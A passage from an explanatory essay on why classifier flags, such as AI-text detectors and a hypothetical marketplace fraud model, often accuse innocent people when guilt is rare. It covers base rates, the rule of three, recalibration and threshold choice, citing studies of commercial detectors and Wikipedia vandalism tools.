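The arithmetic applies to any label, but the low ratios may not apply to content labels, which describe something that already exists, whereas courts are trying to predict something that hasn't happened. Rarity is not a major obstacle if the text states the fact outright. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched five million Texas police reports of car crashes for mentions of a pregnant person, which occur in roughly 1 report in 900. A keyword search found 6,840 candidates, and a model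 that outputs only probabilities confirmed 5,333 of them. When people checked a sample without seeing the model's answers, the estimated detection rate was 99.9 percent and the false-positive rate rounded to 0.0 percent.

AI-text detectors can also do much better than the courts' tools. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested the commercial detector GPTZero on the essays of nearly 7,500 applicants to an American master's programme. At a cautious setting, it flagged between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have played much part, and 29.4 percent of those from 2025. A detector that is better than chance flags machine-written essays at least as often as it flags essays overall, so GPTZero must have caught at least 29 percent of the machine-written ones in 2025. Its likelihood ratio was therefore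 roughly 100 or more, if its false-positive rate stayed the same.

A ratio of 100 would be far too low for the marketplace, but it is plenty for these applicants, since at most about 1 in 100 of the flags from 2025 would be false. In 2020, practically every flag was false because there was almost nothing to find. A detector's record in one setting is therefore weak evidence of its precision in another.

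When invented references are rare, most flags from tools that check academic references will probably be false. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models can tell real references from invented ones, and describes a flag as "an accusation against a named author". Among the independent tools, the model with the best ratio of detections to false positives caught 48 percent of invented references and wrongly flagged 5 percent of real ones. If 2 percent of references are invented, about 16 percent of its flags would be correct. The smaller open models flagged more than 95 percent of all entries, so a flag from one of them was almost no evidence that a reference was invented. A two-stage system that checked databases first and passed unclear cases to a language model had a detection rate of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of about 4 percent. Kim and colleagues treat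 that result as an upper limit because they developed the system's first stage alongside the test. At the same 2 percent base rate, only about a third of its flags would be correct.

Detecting fraud by sellers is more like the courts' problem than the crash reports, at least if the model reads only listings. No classifier can remove errors that arise because two sources could have produced the same document, as Schnell explains for AI-written text. Suppose that 1 honest seller in 1,000 writes listings indistinguishable from a typical fraudster's. A model that flags the fraudsters must also flag those honest sellers, so even the best model's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000.

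Getting past that limit requires different evidence. The likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence can be multiplied if the pieces are independent given whether the seller is guilty. The marketplace's model has a ratio of 45, so an independent check of delivery and refund records with a ratio of 84 would bring the combined ratio to 3,780. Reading the same listing with a larger model may improve the first ratio, but it does not provide a second piece of evidence.

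### Screening the same person repeatedly

A false-positive rate describes a single check, and many systems check the same person again and again. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human-written documents, and an honest author has published 40. If its errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one false label = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 = about 18 percent

A marketplace that rescreens its sellers faces the same problem. If each monthly check made independent errors on 2 percent of honest sellers, more than one in five of them would be falsely labeled within a year. About 214,000 sellers would then be labeled falsely and at most 5,000 correctly, so precision would fall from 18 percent to about 2 percent.

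If the errors are not independent, the average number of false labels stays the same, but fewer people receive them. Suppose 1,000 honest authors have each published 40 documents, and the detector falsely labels 0.5 percent of documents, or about 200. If the errors are independent, about 182 authors receive at least one false label, and most of them receive only one. At the other extreme, the detector reacts to a constant feature of a writer's style, and five authors receive all 200 labels, one on every document they have published. Anyone looking at those five would probably treat 40 labels out of 40 as overwhelming evidence, but the last 39 add no evidence because they repeat the same error.

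Each applicant wrote five admissions essays, which makes it possible to test whether errors on one person's writing are independent. At a loose setting that also counted partly machine-written text, Pangram flagged 2.8 percent of essays from 2022 and at least one essay from 11.9 percent of applicants. Independent errors would have produced about 13 percent, so the errors were close to independent, perhaps because the five essays answered different questions. The same may not be true of 40 articles on one subject, and it certainly can't be assumed for a seller's listing that hasn't changed since the last check.

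### Estimating the base rate

The base rate is the true share of fraudsters among the marketplace's sellers. The easiest mistake is to use the share the model flags instead. The model flags 2.44 percent of sellers, almost five times the true share.

In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a version of BERT, a small language model, to recognise papers that resemble the output of "paper mills", companies that sell fabricated research. It flagged 9.87 percent of 2.6 million cancer papers. An earlier estimate put the share of paper mill papers in biology and medicine as a whole at 3 percent. If that held for cancer research, at most about three in ten of the flagged papers could have come from paper mills. Scancar and colleagues think cancer research could be worse affected, in which case a larger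 share of the flags could be correct. They describe flagging as a statistical screen, not a finding of misconduct, but people who saw a public label on a paper would probably miss that distinction.

If the operator knows the model's error rates, it can correct the flagged share:

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the marketplace this gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, which is the true rate. The correction goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other models' answers.

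When guilt is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the formula's result a lot, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the actual false-positive rate were 2.2 percent instead of 2, the same flagged share would imply a base rate of 0.27 percent and a precision of 10 percent. If it were 1.8 percent, the base rate would be 0.73 percent and the precision 27 percent. An early study of Covid antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. The test's false-positive rate was probably about 0.5 percent but could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the share of positive results that were correct could have been almost anywhere from zero to one.

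The correction also assumes that error rates are the same in the screened population as in the test, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes. It doesn't help when a model flags nobody. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an automated judge reported no defects, so only independent human checks could have shown how many there were.

The operator can avoid these problems by auditing sellers at random, whatever their scores, and investigating each one thoroughly. But a precise estimate requires a large audit. An audit of 1,000 sellers would find about five fraudsters, but it could easily find two or nine. An audit of 10,000 would usually find between 36 and 64, which is precise enough to be useful, but it would be expensive.

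An operator who mainly wants to know the precision can measure it with less work by investigating a random sample of the sellers it plans to label, but it must do this before publishing the labels. If 500 investigations find 92 fraudsters, precision is about 18 percent, give or take three or four points, and the operator doesn't need to estimate the base rate. The sample doesn't show how many fraudsters the model missed. To look for missed cases in their own data, Rafe and Das also had their model read about 500,000 of the crash reports that the keyword search had not selected.

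The operator should repeat the audit after launch. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) describes a pilot by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, in which about two-thirds of the housing benefit claimants whom an algorithm rated high-risk were receiving the wrong amount. The department used that figure to justify applying the system to all claimants. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) cites official figures for three years of real use, in which two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate. The share of flags that were correct had therefore fallen from about two-thirds to one-third. The drop could be explained entirely if wrong payments were less common among ordinary claimants, or if the model worked less well outside the pilot.

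### Checking only the cases that look suspicious

The precision of 18 percent applies if the marketplace screens every seller. Suppose it screens only the 20,000 sellers whose customers have complained about missing goods, and that 10 percent of these are fraudsters. The same model would then produce 1,800 correct labels and 360 false ones, for a precision of 83 percent. To reach 95 percent, it would need a likelihood ratio of 171 instead of 3,780, so it could wrongly flag about 1 honest seller in 190. However, the 3,000 fraudsters without complaints would go unscreened.

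The best reply to the pessimistic estimate above is that hardly anyone runs a detector on a random novel or seller, and that people check when they already have a reason, which raises the base rate and makes a flag more reliable. Because people start with different suspicions, the same flag can also justify different conclusions. If someone already thinks a seller is as likely as not to be a fraudster, a flag with a ratio of 45 raises the probability to 98 percent. For a shopper who knows nothing else about the seller, the correct figure is 18 percent. If that shopper ignores the base rate, they are in effect starting from even odds and will wrongly conclude that the probability is 98 percent.

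The reply is sound if the suspicion comes from evidence the model doesn't use, such as complaints about deliveries when the model reads listings, but much weaker if the suspicion and the model rely on the same cues. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, and that a detector has the same error rates as the marketplace model. A reader who suspects any essay with polished, formulaic prose would suspect 700 of the machine-written essays and 900 of the human ones.

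If the detector's errors have nothing to do with that kind of prose, it flags 630 machine-written essays and 18 human ones among those the reader suspected, and precision is 97 percent. If the detector reacts to the same kind of prose as the reader, all 180 of its false positives are among the suspected essays, and precision is only 80 percent even if it catches all 700 machine-written ones there. Running the detector on all 10,000 essays would have given 83 percent, so in this second case the reader's suspicion makes the flags slightly less reliable while seeming to confirm them.

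Authorship disputes often look like the second case. The Reddit user who first accused *Shy Girl* judged it by its style, and a detector that relies on style may well respond to the same habits. Suspicion based on style is also weak evidence on its own. When Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge a roughly even mix of human and AI essays, GPTZero also flagged about 68 percent of the essays they suspected. If GPTZero's verdicts were correct, that gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

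Adding a second detector does not solve the problem either if it works like the first. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. If the errors had been independent, about three essays at most would have been flagged by all seven detectors, but 18 were. Those detectors are long out of date, but detectors that rely on similar features will still tend to make the same mistakes.

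Complaints can also mislead, because some people attract more of them for reasons unrelated to guilt. Pollanen's paper on the courts gives an invented example of two groups that offend equally often. The police watch one group more closely, so its innocent members have more marks on their records. A rule that counts these marks flags 1.1 percent of innocent people in the less-watched group and 14.8 percent in the closely watched group. At a base rate of 3 percent, precision is 64 percent for the less-watched group and 11 percent for the closely watched group. Sellers whose competitors report them maliciously are in much the same position as the closely watched group.

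An operator who wants to rely on suspicion should therefore measure the false-positive rate again among innocent people who were suspected. If the rate is still 2 percent, the suspicion adds real evidence. In the essay example where the reader and the detector react to the same prose, the rate is 20 percent.

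## Measuring a small model's false-positive rate

The marketplace's 2 percent false-positive rate is an assumption. A real operator has to measure the rate on its own cases, because a model that rarely accuses innocent people in one setting may accuse them often in another. A detector of AI-written text that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged under 2 percent of the texts in one study and 95 percent of the human-written texts in another.

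The test has five steps:

1. Collect cases known to be innocent from the population that the model will screen.
2. Fix the threshold, and anything else that affects the verdict, before seeing the results.
3. Run the model on the innocent cases and count the false labels.
4. Calculate the highest false-positive rate that is reasonably compatible with that count.
5. Repeat the test for each group that the model might treat differently, such as new sellers or people writing in a second language.

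Collecting innocent cases is usually the hardest part. Researchers who study AI-text detectors can use text published before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, because people wrote almost all of it. Nothing similar exists for sellers. An operator could test the model on sellers with years of completed deliveries, but this would understate its false-positive rate because the sample would leave out honest newcomers, who look most like fraudsters.

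A random sample avoids this problem and takes less work than it seems to. Only 0.5 percent of the marketplace's sellers are fraudsters, so nearly everyone in a random sample is innocent, and the operator needs to investigate only the sellers whom the model flags. In a random sample of 12,600 sellers, the current model would flag about 57 fraudsters and 251 honest sellers, so the operator would have to investigate about 308. About six fraudsters would remain among the unflagged sellers, too few to noticeably affect the false-positive rate.

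The operator should choose the threshold on one set of cases and count false labels on another, because a threshold chosen on the same cases will fit chance features of that sample. For example, if the highest score among the innocent cases is 0.93, a threshold of 0.94 guarantees a false-positive rate of zero on those cases but may do much worse on new ones.

### The rule of three

A test with no false labels doesn't show that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false labels in n innocent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

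(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in 3/n appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would produce at least one false label more than 95 percent of the time. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

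Zero false labels in 495 cases therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6 percent, or about 1 in 165. The marketplace needs a rate of at most 1 in 4,200, and showing that takes about 12,600 innocent cases with no false labels. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that an operator can also ask for more certainty. For 99 percent confidence, the operator replaces the 3 with 4.6, and the marketplace needs about 19,300 cases.

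A good model could easily fail the smaller test. If its true rate were 1 in 8,400, half the maximum acceptable rate, it would have only a 22 percent chance of producing no false labels in 12,600 cases. One false label raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the marketplace would need about 19,900 cases to allow for one false label and about 26,400 to allow for two.

The operator should choose the sample size and the number of errors to allow before testing. Otherwise it may keep testing new samples until the model passes. A model with a false-positive rate of exactly 1 in 4,200 would pass the 12,600-case test 5 percent of the time, but would have a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

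Showing that a model's false-positive rate is too high takes far fewer cases than showing that it is acceptably low. At a rate of 2 percent, a model would falsely label about ten of 500 honest sellers, which is enough to rule out publication.

The bound applies separately to each group. If the 12,600 sellers include 200 from one country and the model flags none of them, the rate for that country could still be 1.5 percent. That is more than 60 times the marketplace's limit, and the overall result would not show it.

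### Commercial detectors on human writing

AI-text detectors are the best-studied example because researchers can test them on old human writing. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. They then tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with OpenAI's free 2019 detector. OpenAI's detector is a version of the small language model RoBERTa, trained to recognise text from the early model GPT-2.

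In the first comparison, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75 percent of the human passages in any genre, and none of the novels, blogs or résumés. The other two commercial detectors stayed below 2.5 percent. The RoBERTa model flagged between 31 and 78 percent, depending on the genre.

These figures make all four detectors look better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that best separated the human passages from the AI ones in the same collection. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. An operator checking new texts couldn't have known to use those values.

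A second comparison used the same threshold for every genre, which is closer to real use. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, Originality.ai 0.1 percent, GPTZero 0.7 percent and the RoBERTa model 95 percent. By the rule of three, Pangram's rate on such texts is probably below 0.15 percent, or about 1 in 660. The result is impressive, but the sample is too small to show a rate as low as 1 in 4,200. The novels also all dated from before 2000, so they are a weak guide to how Pangram performs on a recent horror novel such as *Shy Girl*.

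The detectors did worse on very short texts, which matters for anyone judging reviews or listings. Among passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of restaurant reviews and GPTZero 3.3 percent. These rates are rough because the test included only 160 short passages across all genres.

Jabarian and Imas also propose a "policy cap" for comparing detectors whose scores mean different things. The buyer chooses the highest false-positive rate it will accept, adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that cap on a relevant sample, and then compares how much AI text each detector misses.

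With the false-positive rate capped at 0.5 percent, Pangram missed at most 0.35 percent of the text from any of the four language models, while Originality.ai missed between 0.8 and 23 percent. GPTZero missed all of it, because its few false positives had scores as high as real AI text and it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1 percent, GPTZero missed less than 3 percent.

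The policy cap suits an operator that publishes accusations because it puts limiting harm to innocent people first. But the strictest cap in the study was 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000, and 1,992 passages are too few to test it. Pangram had one false positive, which is already 0.05 percent of the sample, five times the cap. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 innocent texts.

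The research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors, from June 2026, on 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It used each detector's default verdict, as most customers would. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, which were almost 10 percent of the fiction tested.

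In the earlier study by Jabarian and Imas, Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.25 percent of excerpts from novels. That study used a different version and settings, so the type of fiction may not explain the whole difference. But a magazine that relied on the earlier figure when screening short stories could have made about 40 times as many false accusations as it expected.

The two perfect scores are also weaker evidence than 495 independent passages would provide. The rule of three assumes independent cases, but Epoch AI took five passages from each author. If a detector's mistakes depend mainly on an author's style, the test has closer to 99 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 3 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Counting five listings by one seller as five independent innocent cases would be the same mistake for the marketplace.

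A detector can also have a low false-positive rate partly because it flags less text of any kind. When the language models imitated a particular author's style, the three detectors missed between 10 and 18 percent of the AI text. An operator should measure the detection rate at the same threshold, since precision depends on both rates.

### Other languages and other lengths

Detectors can falsely flag most human writing in a language they weren't trained on. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) ran five free detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT. TMR RoBERTa flagged 81.4 percent of the passages as AI-written. Desklib flagged 59.3 percent overall and 79.6 percent of student reports and essays.

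A third detector flagged no human passages, but its false-positive rate of zero was useless because it also missed every machine-written passage. Ozaman then reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1 percent of a separate sample of human Kazakh. At those thresholds, no detector caught more than 1.3 percent of the machine-written passages. The detectors flagged human and machine writing about equally often, so a flag was no evidence that a machine had written the passage.

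Shortening passages can raise or lower the share that a detector flags. When Ozaman cut passages to their first 50 words, the share flagged by the Fakespot detector rose from 25.5 to 87.6 percent, while the share flagged by TMR fell from 81.4 to 14.2 percent. An operator therefore can't assume that short texts are always riskier, or correct for length with a general rule. The operator has to test the model on texts as short as those the model will judge.

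Ozaman also trained a small model on Kazakh. It ranked machine-written text above human text almost perfectly, but it wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of human passages at the default threshold of 0.5. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of 391 human passages lowered the rate to 0.8 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.1 to 3.7 percent.

Much of that uncertainty came from the threshold. If an operator picks the threshold that flags exactly 1 percent of 391 passages, the true rate will usually be between 0.4 and 2.6 percent, because only about four passages determine where the threshold falls. This is another reason to count false labels on cases that weren't used to set the threshold.

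The innocent cases may also be faulty. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of the supposedly human passages and judged only 33 to be valid. Most of the others were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation. Bad data doesn't explain the worst result, since TMR flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages. But an operator should read a sample of its "innocent" cases before trusting the count, especially those the model flagged.

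### Non-native and autistic writers

The standard objection to AI-text detectors is that they are unfair to people writing in a second language. It comes largely from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which detectors flagged most of the essays by second-language writers as AI-generated.

Later evidence is mixed. In the admissions essays, Isley and colleagues found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. Their data contained so few false positives that a modest difference would have been hard to detect, but a difference as large as the one reported in 2023 would have been obvious. Ozaman cites a Czech replication that found no systematic bias and a 2026 study that found detectors penalised non-native writers.

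The free detectors remain much less reliable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on 104,752 documents that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, mostly academic papers and application essays. The false-positive rates ranged from 0.0 to 100 percent. Park and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector, regardless of its scoring scale, so the highest rates may mostly reflect a badly placed threshold. The study also included no documents by native speakers, so it can't show that non-native writers are falsely flagged more often.

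The study does show that style affects the verdict. It used documents from a company that sells human editing and compared each one before and after editing. Editing cut the false-positive rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7 to 7.6 percent but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. The paper's tables give different sizes for these shifts but the same directions. One of the three researchers works for the editing company, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited text. Still, each document's author and content stayed the same, so some detectors could falsely label a person's writing as AI-generated simply because they had paid for help with their English.

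Autistic writers have also reported frequent false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5 percent of the others. The autism posts tended to be shorter, which could have explained the gap, but when the researchers cut posts to 300 words, the detector still flagged 1.7 percent of the autism posts and 1.2 percent of the others.

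These results are at best weak evidence about current detectors. Chambers and Kelley tested only one old model and inferred who was autistic from where people posted. Some posts were also written after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags may have been correct. But each group probably included some people who belonged in the other, which would make a real difference look smaller.

If a model falsely accuses 1.2 percent of innocent people in one group and 1.7 percent in another, innocent people in the second group are about 40 percent more likely to be accused. An operator would need to test about 9,000 innocent people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A test of a few hundred people per group would probably miss it, so a report of "no significant difference" from such a test is weak evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

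Four of these studies used a version of OpenAI's 2019 detector with a threshold of 0.5, and their results are wildly different:

| Study | Texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 English passages in six genres | 95% |
| Park and colleagues | 104,752 documents by non-native English speakers | 93% |
| Ozaman | 1,530 Kazakh passages | 12% |
| Chambers and Kelley | 59,947 Reddit posts | 1.7% |

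The researchers may have used different sizes of the model or prepared the texts differently, and one of the teams may have set the model up incorrectly. An operator could make the same mistake. Whatever caused the differences between these figures, nobody could have predicted one from another.

### What counts as a false label

Many detectors have a third verdict, "mixed", for text that they classify as partly human and partly AI. Whether the tester counts it as an accusation can change the false-positive rate more than the choice of detector does. Isley and colleagues report the following rates for applications from before ChatGPT could have played much part:

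| What counts as a flag | Essays, 2020 | Essays, 2021 | Essays, 2022 | Applicants with at least one flag, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 11.9% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts raised Pangram's false-positive rate more than tenfold. GPTZero's rate for the first two years rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues also accepted lower-confidence verdicts. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of that year's flags could be correct, but the pattern was the same in the earlier years.

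If an operator would publish "partly AI-generated" beside someone's name, a "mixed" verdict on human writing is a false accusation and should be counted as a false positive. A supplier that quotes only the rate for its "AI" verdict leaves these cases out.

The gap between the two definitions also varies with the writers or the detector's version. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts on human text as errors, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero returned any. Pangram would have labeled about seven of the 495 passages "AI" or "mixed" at a rate of 1.4 percent, the lowest of the applicants' rates for Pangram.

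Small differences in text preparation can also change a model's verdicts. Isley and colleagues removed leftover headings, formatting and essay questions from the files before their main analysis. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, or 2.7 percent, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. If an operator tests its model on clean text but runs it on raw web pages, the measured rate won't apply.

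### Equally accurate models that accuse different people

A false-positive rate is an average, so two models with the same rate can accuse different people. A number called the random seed controls the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of the model's parameters. Changing the seed can change individual verdicts, even though it has no bearing on anyone's guilt. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models can disagree about individual cases even when they learn from the same data. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity.

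Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how much a small model's verdict on whether a text is toxic depends on the random seed used in training. They trained versions of RoBERTa that differed only in their seed and were about equally accurate overall. On about 30 percent of the texts, at least one version disagreed with the others. A given pair of versions would disagree on fewer texts.

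Some of the disagreements were over texts on which the human annotators had been unanimous, so the difficulty of the texts doesn't fully explain the disagreements. Arbitrary verdicts were more common for texts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. Gomez and colleagues compare such verdicts to a judge deciding a case by coin flip.

The comparison is too harsh for clear cases, where the models agree, but it fits borderline ones well. Suppose the marketplace trains two models that both meet its target of 1 in 4,200, so each falsely labels about 237 honest sellers. If their errors don't overlap, about 474 sellers are at risk, and the seed determines which half the marketplace accuses. A labelled seller cannot find out that another seed would have cleared them.

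Disagreement between retrained models also helps show how strong the evidence against a seller is. If only one of five models flags the seller, the evidence is weak, however high that model's score is. An operator that trains its own model can measure this multiplicity with little compute by running several versions on the same innocent cases and recording how often they disagree. Gomez and colleagues cite work by Marx and colleagues, who argue that developers should report this disagreement rate alongside the error rate.

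Retraining also makes an old test result unreliable. When Ozaman trained one type of Kazakh detector three times with different seeds, the share of machine-written text it caught ranged from 32.4 to 99.7 percent, with thresholds set the same way. The measured rates apply only to the trained model that was tested, so the operator should repeat the test after every update. This is harder with a bought detector, because suppliers can change their models without telling customers.

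### Workado's 98 percent

Suppliers often advertise a single accuracy figure, the share of all verdicts that are correct. When guilt is rare, this figure is almost useless for measuring false accusations. On the marketplace, a model that never flagged anyone would be 99.5 percent accurate.

Workado sold an AI-text detector that it advertised as over 98 percent accurate on all types of AI-generated text. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Workado lacked adequate evidence for this claim. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), testing showed that the detector was around 53 percent accurate on non-academic text.

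The 53 percent figure is less clear than that remark suggests. The FTC's notice describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text, and Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* also reports that the detector correctly identified AI-generated text 53.2 percent of the time. If these descriptions are right, 53 percent is a detection rate. A detector with that rate would be much better than a coin toss if it never flagged human writing, but useless if it flagged half of it. Neither account gives the false-positive rate, the share of human writing wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

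The FTC attributed the poor result to the detector's training data. Workado had advertised that the detector was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. The FTC alleged that it was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain text. Workado hadn't built or trained the model, and it hadn't tested whether the advertised accuracy held for its customers' texts.

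*FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, by the law firm FKKS, reports that Workado settled and that the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence, and requires it to describe that evidence on its website. An operator should ask any supplier for the same kind of evidence in a form the operator can check: how many innocent cases the supplier tested, where those cases came from, which model version and threshold the supplier used, and how many of the cases the model flagged.

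## Setting the threshold and deciding when to abstain

Once the operator has a cost ratio and a probability of guilt for each seller, a short calculation gives the rule for publishing. Let C_FP be the harm of a false label, C_FN the harm of a missed wrongdoer, and p the probability that a particular seller is guilty. Publishing does harm only if the seller is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence does harm only if the seller is guilty, so its expected harm is p × C_FN. Publishing is better when the first figure is smaller than the second, which works out as:

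publish if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

At the marketplace's ratio of 19 to 1, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. It would be 0.83 at 5 to 1 and 0.98 at 50 to 1.

Every published label has to pass this test, even when the batch's average does. Suppose the marketplace labels 100 sellers, of whom 90 are each 99 percent likely to be guilty and ten are each 60 percent likely. The average is 95.1 percent, so the batch does slightly more good than harm. But the ten weak labels would catch six fraudsters and accuse four honest sellers, and those four accusations do as much harm as missing 76 fraudsters. Without the weak labels, the batch's net benefit rises from the equivalent of two fraudsters caught to 72. The earlier limit of one false label per 4,200 honest sellers is therefore too loose as a target. At that limit a whole batch only breaks even, and such a batch will usually contain labels that do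 more harm than good.

A threshold chosen for another purpose can be badly wrong for accusations. *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, used a threshold of 0.425 because false positives and missed attacks cancelled out at that value. That is sensible for estimating how common attacks are. But although the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.34 percent of innocent comments, 37 percent of the comments it flagged were innocent.

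### Why a score of 0.95 can mean 9 percent

The 0.95 in the rule is a probability of guilt, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases. Even if such a model is perfectly calibrated on its training data, its scores describe a marketplace where half the sellers are fraudsters. The operator can correct for this by converting the score to odds:

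true odds = score odds × (local odds of guilt / odds of guilt in the training data)

A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1 and the marketplace's are 1 to 199, so the true odds are 19 to 199, a probability of about 9 percent. A true probability of 95 percent would require score odds of about 3,780 to 1, or a raw score of roughly 0.9997.

Software that rounds to three decimal places shows every score of 0.9995 or higher as 1.000, but at the marketplace's base rate a score of 0.9995 corresponds to only a 91 percent probability. The operator should therefore store the unrounded odds or their logarithm.

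An operator could instead retrain the model on a different mix of cases. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to change the share of innocent training examples so that an ordinary classifier takes the cost ratio into account, but Elkan argues that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods. Moving the threshold after training is also easier to undo if the operator revises the cost ratio.

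The odds correction assumes that the score was calibrated for the training mix, and that local fraudsters and honest sellers look like those in the training data, so that only their proportions differ. Neither assumption is safe with a model that someone else trained.

### Recalibrating on local cases

An operator can avoid both assumptions by recalibrating. It investigates a sample of its own sellers at each score level, then replaces each score with the share of sampled sellers at that level who turned out to be guilty. Those shares already reflect the local base rate, so they need no further correction.

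*RAID* (2024), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, tested detectors on new material and found that neural detectors at commonly used thresholds often flagged more than 10 percent of human text as AI-written, and never less than 1 percent. It concludes that anyone using an open-source detector must first calibrate it on human writing of the kind it will judge.

The threshold needed for a given false-positive rate also differs between language editions of Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, uses a model to score how likely an edit is to need undoing and highlights edits for volunteers based on that score. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, the threshold must be 0.56 on German Wikipedia and 0.845 on Indonesian Wikipedia to keep the false-positive rate at 15 percent.

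Copying a threshold from one site to another can go wrong on a large scale. Foundation staff had estimated that a threshold of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1 percent on Indonesian Wikipedia. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, they applied it to a week of edits on Simple English Wikipedia in January 2026. The software would have undone about 580 edits that week, or 83 a day, compared with the 509 that everyone on the site had undone. One of the staff concluded that the threshold probably didn't suit the site.

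Recalibration works least well for the highest scores, which are the ones an accuser relies on. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reports on 10,000 random edits to Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. Seventeen were vandalism, and all 17 scored 93 percent or more. About 100 edits scored that high, so each had roughly a 17 percent chance of being vandalism. The researchers estimated that they would need to label 100,000 to a million edits to get a representative set of vandal edits.

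The marketplace would have a similar problem. If its strict threshold caught 30 percent of fraudsters, a random sample of 10,000 sellers would contain about 15 fraudsters above it. Even if every seller above the threshold in that sample proved guilty, the true share of fraudsters among all sellers above it could plausibly be as low as 82 percent. Estimating that share by extending a curve fitted to the plentiful lower scores would only be a guess.

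The operator can do better by investigating sellers close to the proposed threshold instead of sampling at random. If 190 of the 200 sellers just above it are guilty, the share of guilty sellers there is 95 percent, give or take three points. A small site may not have 200 such sellers, and then it can't show that its weakest labels are accurate enough to publish.

### Adding review by a person

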